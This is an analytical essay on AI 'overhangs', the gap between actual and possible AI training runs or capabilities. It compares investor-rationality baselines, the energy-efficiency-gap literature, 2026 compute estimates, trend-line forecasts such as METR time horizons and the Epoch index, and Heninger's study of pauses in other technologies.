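One commenter wondered why Google hadn't already trained larger models if they were such a good investment. Google had invented the Transformer, on which GPT-3 is based, and the commenter noted that Google and DeepMind, its AI lab, "aren't stupid". The commenter considered that Google might have trained larger models in secret, or that developers might have to learn to train each size before they can attempt the next. A more general version of the objection is that competent people with plenty of money rarely leave a very profitable project unfunded, so a project's lack of funding is evidence that it isn't very profitable.

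The writer Gwern replied that the large labs had the money and the chips but did not believe in scaling. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020), an essay that includes much of this reply, describes that belief as the view that simple neural networks become generally intelligent if developers make them large enough and train them on enough varied data. On Gwern's account, Google Brain, the company's other AI lab, was too practical and short-term to gamble on scaling. DeepMind expected to assemble intelligence piece by piece, with the brain as its guide, and saw no reason to hurry. OpenAI had much less money than DeepMind and could not have won by DeepMind's methods, so it bet on scale. Gwern concluded that the limiting factor was "less hardware than human". In October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3, no other lab had published a comparable model.

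Gwern inferred what the labs believed from their projects and their researchers' public remarks, but the same behaviour could also reflect doubts about commercial value. Another commenter couldn't think what Google would use GPT-3 for, and wondered how many people there could approve a $15m expense. Gwern's side answered that better text processing could be worth billions to Google's search and advertising business. Executives who doubted that would have held back even if they fully accepted that scale makes models smarter.

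Later events favour Gwern's view. When asked again two years later, he said that both Google labs had moved enormously towards scaling. Google could easily have afforded such models in 2020, so a lack of money can't explain the delay. But its researchers had seen what GPT-3 could do before they changed their minds, so the change doesn't show that their earlier doubts were unreasonable.

Someone else in the discussion asked whether there wasn't at least a 30% chance that Google was right. The reply was that, even so, the other 70% made it absurd not to spend a billion on being first with a trillion-dollar technology. If the winner collects $1tn, a $1bn bet pays off on average at any chance of success above 0.1%. But if rivals copy the model and leave the winner only $2bn, the bet needs a 50% chance to break even. The table's competition row, which Jones thought minor, can therefore matter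 more than any disagreement about whether scaling works.

Gwern later suggested that GPT-3 had used up the overhang for one class of budget, the amount a company gives a small computer-science project. Much larger models were still possible, but they would need the kind of money spent on developing a drug or building a particle collider, and nobody who controlled such sums had decided to spend them on AI. The gap after GPT-3 was about zero when measured against the small-project budget, but 2.6 orders of magnitude when measured against one of Waymo's $2bn funding rounds. Gwern also listed other overhangs that GPT-3 had left untouched, including the savings from compute that halves in price every year or two.

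An older case fits this description. As Gwern recounts, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1998 that computers powerful enough for serious AI research would exist long before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for more prestigious work such as physics simulations. He expected AI to have to wait until an ordinary workstation was powerful enough. In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom, on two graphics cards that listed for about $500 each. An overhang in supercomputers had existed for years, and it closed when hardware within a student's budget became powerful enough.

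### Three meanings of "rational"

An investor who wants the most profitable run compares the expected revenue $R$ of each size of run $C$ with its cost $K$, and picks the size with the largest difference:

$$C^{*} = \arg\max_{C}\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[R(C)] - K(C)\bigr)$$

Calling $C^{*}$ the rational size does not specify whose expectations go into the formula or whose gains and losses count. People who talk about overhangs use at least three versions. The rational run may be the most profitable one given the investor's own beliefs, the most profitable one given how the technology really behaves, or the best one for society.

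If the investor's own beliefs set the baseline, an overhang is nearly impossible. Suppose a company thinks a $1bn training run has a 2% chance of earning $20bn and will otherwise earn nothing. The expected revenue is $400m, so the company declines. It is already spending what a rational investor with its beliefs would spend, so there is no gap. Any gap that remains comes from friction. A company that changed its mind last week has not yet built anything, and a large one may employ researchers who believe in a project and managers who don't. The believers may also work at a different organisation from the one with the money. On Gwern's account, this was the situation in 2020, when OpenAI had the conviction but lacked Google's cash. Investors can close such a gap by funding the believers, and OpenAI had set up a for-profit company so that they could.

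If the baseline is the spending that the true returns would justify, the same company may have a large overhang. If larger models would earn $20bn, it should have spent $1bn rather than the $5m that GPT-3's compute cost, a gap of 2.3 orders of magnitude. If they would earn nothing, there was no gap. The company behaves the same way in both cases, so an observer can't tell from its behavior whether there is an overhang. Anyone who claims one at the time is claiming to understand the technology better than the people who decide what to spend. Some people do, and Jones and Gwern may have been examples, but the claim usually can't be tested until somebody has paid for the larger run.

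Even then the test is imperfect. The largest known run today used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, but developers had better methods, cheaper chips and more customers by the time they trained it, so its existence doesn't prove that a run 100 times GPT-3's size would have made money in 2020. Hindsight is also a poor standard, since a bad bet can still pay off. A fairer test is whether the evidence available at the time supported the investment. Gwern notes that GPT-3's performance lay on a curve that OpenAI had published in advance, which was a good reason to expect further gains. But he knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, at what size the model's new abilities would appear, or who could say what the next improvement would bring.

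If the baseline is what would be good for society, the gap can change sign. A lab that trains a very capable model bears only part of the harm if the model causes an accident or helps a criminal. When the rest of the harm is large enough, the best run for society is smaller than the one the lab would choose, and maybe smaller than the one it has already done. Society can also have reason to want larger runs than investors do. If rivals quickly copy every advance, most of the benefit goes to customers and competitors, so a run that benefits the world more than it costs could still lose money for the lab.

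The invented lab's largest run used 1e25 FLOP. Whether it has an overhang depends on which version of this baseline applies. The earlier figure of 5e25 FLOP for a rational investor depends on the unstated assumptions that larger models would sell well and that the lab had failed to see this. All the reference levels are also invented.

| What "rational" means | Further assumption | Reference level (FLOP) | Gap |
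|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable on the lab's own beliefs | The lab acts on them | 1e25 | 0 |
| Profitable given the truth | Larger models sell well | 5e25 | 0.7 |
| Profitable given the truth | Larger models sell no better than small ones | 1e24 | −1.0 |
| Good for society | Most of the benefit goes to people who pay the lab nothing | 2e26 | 1.3 |
| Good for society | Larger models cause serious accidents | 2e24 | −0.7 |

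Jones used two of these meanings in the same comment. He still believed that companies were spending far less than would be profitable, but he wrote of their failure to spend more, "I am not unhappy about this." A reader of the discussion had a similar worry about Gwern's reply, which amounted to a persuasive essay on why other companies should compete with OpenAI. Both Jones and the reader thought that more spending would be profitable and hoped that companies would not do it.

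### The same dispute about energy

Economists have argued about a similar gap in energy use for decades. Efficient heaters, lamps and insulation often seem to save more money than they cost, yet many households and companies don't buy them. Engineers who add up the savings find a very large gap between actual and optimal energy use. Jaffe and Stavins (1994), in *The Energy-Efficiency Gap*, replied that the size of the gap depends on how one defines the optimum, and they distinguished five definitions. *Energy Efficiency Gap/Paradox and Market Barriers* describes several of them by the obstacles assumed to be removed, and each of these definitions has a rough counterpart in AI.

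| Optimum | What one imagines away | Rough counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' potential | Market failures in the adoption of efficient technology, such as poor information | Any lab with a profitable project can find investors |
| Technologists' potential | Also other barriers, such as inertia | Executives also drop their doubts about scaling |
| Hypothetical potential | Also failures in the energy market, such as wrong prices | Nvidia also sells chips at a competitive price |
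| Narrow social optimum | Only the market failures that are worth the cost of fixing | Governments or investors fix only what repays the effort |
| True social optimum | Also harm to the environment | Labs also pay for the harm their models do to others |

Jones's estimate at $1,000 per PFLOPS-day resembles the technologists' potential, and his estimate at $25 is closer to the hypothetical potential. His gap was so wide because he assumed away one obstacle after another, and each assumption made the achievable training run larger.

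A later review, *Assessing the Energy-Efficiency Gap* (Gerarden, Newell and Stavins, 2015), distinguishes an "energy paradox", in which people fail to adopt technologies that would pay off for them, from an "energy-efficiency gap", in which people fail to adopt technologies that would be efficient for society. Writers on AI use "overhang" for both, which makes it easy to mistake "this would be profitable" for "this ought to happen", or the reverse.

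Much of the dispute concerns costs that engineers leave out. Gerarden and colleagues break the decision down into the purchase price $K$ of a piece of equipment with annual energy use $E$, its yearly running cost $O$ at an energy price $P_E$, a factor $D$ that converts future costs into today's money using a discount rate $r$ and a time horizon $T$, and everything else:

$$\text{total cost} = K(E) + O(E, P_E)\cdot D(r, T) + \text{other costs}$$

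Suppose that insulating an attic costs $1,000 in materials and labour and saves $200 a year for ten years. At an interest rate of 5%, the savings are worth about $1,540 today, so on these figures alone the owner would gain $540 by insulating. But somebody has to clear the attic first, and one study in the review put such opportunity costs at more than twice the cost of materials and labour. If they add $2,000, insulating loses the owner about $1,460, and leaving the attic alone is the sensible choice. In a British experiment, more people insulated their attics when somebody offered to clear them, which suggests that the trouble of clearing really had deterred them.

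An investor may also do better to delay an irreversible investment with an uncertain return, even if investing now would be profitable. Gerarden and colleagues cite an estimate that companies in the Swedish energy and heating sector wanted a return of about 3.5 times their cost of capital before they invested. At that threshold, a company with a 5% cost of capital would turn down a project that yields 15%. An engineer would count the rejected project as part of the gap.

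Both arguments apply to training runs, and the second may apply more strongly to them than to insulation. A run is irreversible, because nobody can get the chip time back, and its return is very uncertain. Waiting also makes a run cheaper. If each year a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute and better methods cut the compute needed to a third, a result that costs $1bn today will cost about $250m next year. A company that expects to earn less than $750m from having the model a year early should wait, even if the run would be profitable now. The argument fails when a rival would use the year to take the market. Google had few rivals at this scale in 2020, so some of its apparent reluctance may have been a rational choice to wait.

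Allcott and Greenstone reviewed the evidence on energy in 2012 and concluded that the inefficiencies were substantially smaller than engineers had calculated. Gerarden and colleagues found some evidence for every type of explanation of the gap, including market failures, buyers' errors of judgement and errors in the engineers' models. Studies of car buyers disagree about whether buyers undervalue fuel savings at all. An estimate built from budgets and list prices, like Jones's, probably overstates the gap for similar reasons. How much it overstates the gap is hard to measure because there is no revenue data for a model that hasn't been built, whereas for insulation an economist can compare the bills of people with insulated and uninsulated attics.

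### The room to enlarge a run in 2026

Investors are no longer ignoring AI. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, used about 5e26 FLOP to train xAI's Grok 4. Many developers don't publish such figures, so newer models may have taken more. Enough chips already exist for a larger run. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used the equivalent of fewer than 4 million. ClawdBytes (2026), a website that summarised the analysis, puts OpenAI's share at roughly 1.7 million, inferred from data centres with 1.9 gigawatts of power.

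An H100 can perform at most 1.979e15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, the standard that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses to compare chips. Training never reaches the full speed. At a third of it, one H100 performs about 5e21 FLOP in three months, and slightly fewer than 100,000 of them could repeat Grok 4's run in that time. Larger groups of chips could do much more:

| Chips used for three months | Run (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 | Gap |
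|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of OpenAI's | 2.2e27 | 4 times | 0.6 |
| Half of OpenAI's | 4.4e27 | 9 times | 0.9 |
| All of OpenAI's | 8.7e27 | 17 times | 1.2 |
| All of Google's | 2.6e28 | 51 times | 1.7 |
| All the world's | 8.2e28 | 164 times | 2.2 |

The table assumes that chips run at a third of their maximum speed. At a sixth, every gap would fall by 0.3. The table also assumes that chips in different data centres can work on one model without much loss. This would require solving a larger version of the networking problem that Jones thought might take more than months to solve. Google's row uses Epoch AI's estimate of 5 million H100-equivalents and assumes that Google would cut off its cloud customers.

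OpenAI could therefore train something perhaps ten times larger than Grok 4 within a few months. A rational investor probably wouldn't want it to, because the chips are already in use. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that one very large run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which an analyst quoted in the article called "pretty irresponsible". According to one estimate in the same article, OpenAI uses 44% of its compute for inference. If half went to a single run, only 6% would remain for all other training and for the experiments researchers use to decide what to train next. A lab could cut inference instead, but it would have to turn away customers.

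In 2020, a company could have paid for a training run 100 times larger with a sum equal to 1% of its peers' combined budgets, and would hardly have noticed the expense. In 2026, a much larger run would mostly mean giving up other uses of the chips, and a count of chips doesn't show how valuable those uses are. An estimate based on all of OpenAI's chips gives a gap of 1.2 orders of magnitude. If OpenAI wanted to maximize profit, it might use only a quarter of them, which would reduce the gap to 0.6, and it might already be doing what it considers best.

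More money would help only slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their chips from cloud companies. In principle they could rent more at short notice, but other customers hold contracts for much of the rest and would want compensation. New chips take time to install. The figure of 16 million chips in operation is an estimate of about 20 million sold, minus those sold in the last quarter, which Epoch AI assumes were not yet running. If that is right, buyers had paid for 25% more chips than they could use. Power is also a limit. At about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, doubling OpenAI's chips would take another 1.9 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors.

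The pace of construction gives a rough idea of what investors can achieve when they are willing to pay. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of built and planned sites, the computing power of the largest AI data centre doubles every seven months, which means it grows by a factor of 1.8, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, in half a year. The analysis runs to April 2028, when the largest site would be about six times as powerful as the largest in October 2026. This is extremely fast for construction, but much slower than Jones's hundredfold increase within months. The analyst in Transformer's article considered it unrealistic for capacity to grow even tenfold each year, as it would have to for models to become 100 times larger every two years.

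A lab can also run its chips for longer. Doubling a run from three months to six adds another 0.3 orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018 to longer training. It expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027 because, beyond a certain length, a developer who starts later with better chips and methods will finish with a better model than one who started early. A rational investor would therefore not pay for the extra months.

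So far the gap has been measured by what labs could do and what they believe will pay. Measured against actual future revenue, it could also be negative. In 2020 the risk was that investors were wrong to doubt scaling. By 2026 data centres were being planned years ahead on the assumption that scaling would pay off, and that assumption could be wrong. If customers turn out to be willing to pay only for models that take 1e26 FLOP to train, Grok 4's training run was already five times too large, which is a gap of −0.7 orders of magnitude.

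## A continued trend as the baseline

A trend line needs only past data, whereas the best feasible run depends on undiscovered methods and the most profitable run depends on revenue that nobody has earned yet. An analyst fits a line to past progress, extends it to today and compares it with the best existing system. If progress has fallen below the line, there is an overhang, which a sudden jump back to the line would eliminate. By this baseline, the invented lab had no overhang, because its largest run was already twice the size that the trend predicted.

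The trend line depends on the choice of metric, starting date and type of curve, and changing any one of them can turn an overhang into a lead.

### Jumps counted in years

AI Impacts has compared a wide range of technologies with their earlier trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. It expresses each jump as the number of years by which the progress came early:

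$$\text{discontinuity} = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

Here $x$ is the level of the metric (or its logarithm, if growth was exponential), $t$ is the date and $r$ is the earlier rate of progress per year. Suppose a metric rises by 2 units a year until it reaches 600, and five years later an invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

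AI Impacts reports jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, and counts a jump as large if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation. Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had a large one. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. One was the arrival of nuclear weapons, which represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so their results are at best an upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

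Neither of the AI trends in the collection had a jump of ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose fairly smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two graphics cards, used computing power that AI researchers had long lacked. It was still less than ten years ahead of the trend in the previous two years of contest results, a jump too small for AI Impacts to report.

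Ten years is a very high threshold for anything that grows as fast as AI. At fourfold growth a year, a training run ten years ahead of schedule would be a million times larger than expected. If the invented lab moved overnight from its largest run to one on all the world's chips, a thousandfold increase, AI Impacts would count the jump as about five years of progress and exclude it.

The measure also does not count catch-up. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, if a metric stands still for a hundred years and then makes all the expected progress at once, the discontinuity is zero. The release of an overhang looks just like this when a trend is the baseline, so the rarity of large discontinuities is weak evidence that overhangs are rare.

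### When the data begin

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, publishes the trend that people most often extend. The trend tracks models' time horizons, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take human experts. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

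In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that the horizon doubled every 196 days on data since 2019, every 131 days on data since 2023 and every 89 days on data since 2024. A doubling time of $d$ days implies growth by a factor of $2^{365/d}$ in a year.

Suppose no developer releases a better model for a year, and then somebody releases one whose horizon is 8 times the previous record. The gaps, in orders of magnitude, depend on where the data start:

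| Data since | Growth predicted for the year | Gap just before the release | Gap just after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6x | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 2023 | 6.9x | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 17x | 1.2 | 0.3 |

By the longest trend, the new model more than makes up for the lost year and arrives about seven months early. But it is three months late by the most recent trend, so part of the overhang remains. People who feared a dangerous jump and people who thought AI was slowing down could both cite this model as evidence.

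Changing the test tasks has a similar effect. The 89-day doubling time comes from METR's revised set of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which means growth of 10x a year instead of 17x. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements, so the January figures are no longer exact.

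AI Impacts uses a rule of thumb to choose the period. When a metric seems to enter a faster phase, its researchers generally start a new trend at the third point, so it takes two jumps in a row to change the baseline. Developers have released many more than three record-setting models since 2024, so this rule favours the faster trend.

Even so, the fast line may be a poor baseline. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers had used little compute for it before 2024, so they could increase its share quickly, but only for a while. If this explanation is right, the fast line reflects the release of an overhang in reinforcement learning. Anyone who used that line as the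 baseline would report a new overhang as soon as progress returned to its normal pace.

### The kink in Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar change of pace. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

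In April 2024 the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 127.6. At the old rate, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 145, and at the new rate about 160. According to Epoch AI, the actual best score was 162.5, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That was more than two years ahead of the old trend but roughly in line with the new one.

A trend line drawn in hindsight can create an overhang that nobody could have seen at the time. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5, the best score rose by an average of 11.2 points a year. A straight line between the two models passes through 138 in April 2024, which puts GPT-4 Turbo more than 10 points below the line, or about 11 months behind it. An observer in 2026 could call this gap an overhang that reasoning models later released, but the line depends on scores from the two years after April 2024.

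Epoch AI has described a single breakpoint as a simplification, because real accelerations might be more continuous. The kink also depends on the index's scale, since the size of a point is set by the statistical model behind the index. *General capability*, another forum post, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. On a scale where every point above 127 counted for half as much, all the models would keep their order, but the kink would almost vanish.

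Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight types of curve on four metrics. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, used it to predict results up to six months ahead, and repeated this with progressively more data. This is a better way to choose a baseline than judging by eye, because it scores each curve only on data the curve hasn't been fitted to. Three metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. On these, the best predictions came from using one straight line for reasoning models and another for all other models. Several other curves did nearly as well, so the tests didn't establish a precise rate of growth.

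The fourth metric, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its problems and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The metric also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect. Still, a forecaster who relied on this test would have no reason to think anything unusual happened in 2024.

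The baseline can also depend on which models are included. According to the website Globaïa, METR estimated in an assessment dated 5 November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR's benchmark trend was higher than Anthropic's published figure, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Outsiders, who can only fit a line to public models, would have drawn a lower baseline. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

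### Straight lines and S-curves

The type of curve can change the result, even with the same data and starting date. Ships grew much larger in the nineteenth century, and the steamship Great Eastern was far larger than any before it. AI Impacts estimates that it was around 400 years ahead of its time if ship size was growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth followed a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date.

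A similar dispute concerns METR's data. METR fits an exponential curve, on which the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed rate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fits 15 of METR's record-setting models with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that steepens and then levels off. The curve is steepest at 6 June 2025. If this fit is right, growth began to slow after that date, and the slowdown would look like a growing overhang when measured against METR's curve.

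METR had rejected sigmoids because the early part of one looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Ge and colleagues' curve fit the data much more closely than METR's, but they measured the errors in minutes, which gives the newest models most of the weight. They wrote that the data alone could not rule out either curve, and that they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

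Later models provide evidence against the simple sigmoid. Such a curve levels off at twice the height of its steepest point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, so a curve that was steepest then would level off somewhere between three and four hours. By April 2026 the longest horizon was about 17 hours, according to Globaïa. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, but the estimate would have to be more than four times too high for the true horizon to fit under that ceiling.

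Ge and colleagues' other model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. Each technology grows fastest as the previous one matures, so the product can look like steady exponential growth until the last technology levels off. Growth then continues only if somebody finds another technology of the same importance, which a fitted curve can't predict.

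Optical cables have developed in this way. Engineers measure them by the amount of data they carry multiplied by the distance they carry it. Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a search for past overhangs published by AI Impacts, describes a clear long-term trend in this measure, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. The long-term trend is a chain of S-curves, each from a new generation of cable. Most new generations needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came later than the others and brought faster growth.

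During the wait, cables were below the trend, so there was an overhang by this baseline. But engineers could not have closed this gap by spending more on the cables they knew how to make, because the fourth generation only worked once they had all three changes. Measured against known methods, the overhang was close to zero. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more, as expected, since its measure ignores catch-up.

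Particle accelerators show the same pattern over a longer period. Their record collision energy rose along three S-curves, from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010. Each time, progress slowed as existing designs reached diminishing returns and sped up when physicists found a new design. Here too, AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more.

In such cases, the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of trend line. Suppose each generation of a technology improves performance tenfold in two years and then stalls for three, and the next generation begins in year 5. The table gives the gap just before that generation starts and in year 7, when it has delivered its tenfold gain.

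| Line drawn through | Gap in year 5 | Gap in year 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The first two years of rapid growth | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The peak of each generation | 0.6 | 0 |
| The start of each generation | 0 | −0.6 |
| The three years without progress | 0 | −1.0 |

Only the line through the peaks gives the gap that people expect from an overhang, one that opens and then closes. Yet the technology behaves the same way in every row, and its engineers never leave a working design unused.

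### A forecast without a cause

The main advantage of this baseline is that a forecaster can state it in advance and anybody can check it later. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that extending a steady line by a year or two often works reasonably well. It objects that people usually want to know what will happen when the line reaches a certain height, and the line doesn't show this. An overhang of 0.3 orders of magnitude in time horizon has the same problem, since nobody knows what a model could do to the world once it had closed the gap.

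One recent forecast shows how such a check works. *Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict time horizons for models that have to answer without written reasoning. Its median forecast was that these could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The researchers later tested GPT-6 Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. Astra came out in September 2026, so even at 8 minutes it was more than a year ahead of the forecast, and at 30 minutes it was about three years ahead. The researchers had published the forecast before the test, so they couldn't adjust it to fit the result.

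But a fitted line doesn't cause anything. If progress falls below it, nothing pulls progress back up unless the thing that drove the growth is still available. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that compute drove the growth in METR's horizon. In their model, a horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ and on algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that use compute $E$. Both the horizon and total compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, from which they derive that one growth rate is a constant multiple of the other:

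$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = c\,\frac{d\log(E+C)}{dt}$$

If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon. On METR's longest trend, the horizon would then be only 13 times as long after four years, instead of about 170 times. A forecaster who had extended the old trend would report an overhang of 1.1 orders of magnitude, even though there might be no idle chips to close it with. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, Whitfill and colleagues expect a one-month horizon in 2033, while extending the trend gives 2029.

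Their evidence for the model is limited. In two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate, but the rise flattened somewhat for the largest models. The model also assumes that compute, not researchers' labour, limits the search for better algorithms. If labour turned out to matter more and AI systems took over much of that research, progress could speed up even while compute growth slowed.

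Measuring against a trend line can also miss unused capacity. Past growth came partly from labs using money and chips they could have used earlier, so the trend already includes the usual rate at which labs take up unused capacity, and a gap appears only when that rate changes.

Suppose a company spends 1/256 of what it could afford on training and quadruples its spending every year, while chips and methods stay the same. Its unused budget starts at 2.4 orders of magnitude. For four years its training runs grow fourfold a year, in line with the trend, so there is no overhang relative to the trend. By then the company is spending all it can, and in the fifth year its runs stop growing. Continuing the trend would require another fourfold increase, so there is now an overhang of 0.6 orders of magnitude relative to the trend, even though the company has no unused budget.

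## The world without a pause as the baseline

A pause is a known cause of slower progress, so one can measure an overhang against where AI would be if nobody had paused. A line fitted to past data, by contrast, doesn't explain why progress fell below it. Jeffrey Heninger used the no-pause baseline in the study AI Impacts published in December 2023. He imagined a worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that starts tomorrow, lasts five years and then ends completely, while chips keep improving. He defined the overhang as the difference between capabilities as the pause has left them and what they "could be if the pause had never been enacted, or were completely lifted".

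An AI overhang can be measured against a world that never paused or a world that ends a five-year pause today. In the first, labs have had five more years to raise money, win customers and train larger models. In the second, they have today's chips and money but five-year-old models. People who worry about overhangs also expect capabilities to return to their previous trend after the pause, which makes that trend a third baseline.

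### Three gaps from one pause

Suppose the invented lab pauses for two years after its run of 1e25 FLOP. Until then its runs had grown fivefold a year, and a dollar had bought 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before. Without the pause, growth at that pace would have brought its largest run to 2.5e26 FLOP, 25 times as much. If compute kept getting cheaper at the same rate during the pause, the old budget buys only about twice as much when the pause ends (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). To reach 2.5e26 FLOP in its next run, the lab would have to spend almost 13 times as much as it has ever spent on one run.

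These growth rates are round numbers and slightly high. At the *International AI Safety Report*'s rates of 4x and 1.35x, the two gaps are 16x and 1.8x.

The old trend and the world without a pause are the same baseline only if the trend would have continued without a pause. If an electricity shortage would have slowed growth to a doubling each year, the lab would have reached only 4e25 FLOP without a pause.

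| Baseline | Assumption | Reference level (FLOP) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | Fivefold growth a year | 2.5e26 | 1.4 |
| World without a pause | Growth would have continued | 2.5e26 | 1.4 |
| World without a pause | Growth would have slowed to 2x a year | 4e25 | 0.6 |
| End of the pause | Same budget as before | 2e25 | 0.3 |
| End of the pause | Ten times the budget | 2e26 | 1.3 |

Only the gap at the end of the pause limits how far AI can jump. The gap to the world without a pause measures how much progress the pause has prevented, and people who favour a pause want it to be large. If a pause leaves AI 25 times below where it would have been, and labs can immediately recover only a factor of two, the pause has done what its supporters hoped. Anyone who cites the 25-fold gap as a danger also has to show that labs could multiply their spending by 13 within months. Some might manage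 it if existing models kept earning money throughout the pause.

### Several hundred graphs

To see whether other technologies had jumped after a pause, Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technical progress. They came from 21 case studies by AI Impacts and from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly record a product's cost and output over time. He searched them for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. The pause needed an outside cause, such as war or regulation, and the later growth had to come from an input that had improved during the pause, as chips might for AI. Requiring an outside cause ruled out optical cables and particle accelerators, which had paused for technical reasons.

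The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war shifted industry to higher priorities. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and substantial progress resumed only in 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines developed for military aircraft. Jet-powered cars raised the record very quickly for two years, though not quite to the 1920–1940 trend line, and then progress stopped again.

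The land speed record was the only case Heninger found in which an outside event caused a pause and faster growth followed. He thought it a poor guide to AI because little depends on the record. Even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars, and somebody might have built a jet-powered car sooner if speed on land had mattered more.

Heninger also considered bans that governments later reversed completely. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while manufacturing in general improved and other countries kept producing alcohol at scale. An overhang should have made alcohol much cheaper soon after the ban ended. He found no comparable price data, so he looked at consumption, which was lower after Prohibition than before it. This is weak evidence against an overhang, since the ban ended during the Great Depression, when people had less money for drink.

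Heninger's last example is nuclear power. Plants in the United States became steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. If the trend from 1963 to 1966 had continued to the present, a plant would cost about a millionth of what it does now. Advocates of nuclear power say that lighter regulation could cut costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s, but they don't predict anything close to a millionfold drop. Heninger took this as a sign that people do not expect overhangs in other fields. The gap is 1 order of magnitude if the baseline is the cost advocates expect after deregulation, and 6 if it is the old trend. Heninger thought the trend would probably have broken down anyway, in which case the gap to a world without the stricter rules is smaller than 6 orders of magnitude, though nobody knows by how much.

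His answer to the question in the study's title, whether other technologies offer examples of overhang, was "No". He suggested several reasons, which he called speculative:

- Governments seldom repeal a ban completely. The coalition that won the ban still exists when it is due to expire, and the industry that opposed it has become poorer. Scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the suspension with guidelines a year later, but the rules are still stricter than they were before 1974.
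- A ban drives away investors and talented people. Money may come back quickly, but people who have built careers elsewhere will return more slowly, if at all.
- The input may stop improving as fast. Record-breaking cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips, and the only one for Google's TPUs.

The point about repeal concerns whether a pause will end, so someone who fears a jump after a fixed-length pause can accept that point and still worry. The other two points concern the size of the jump.

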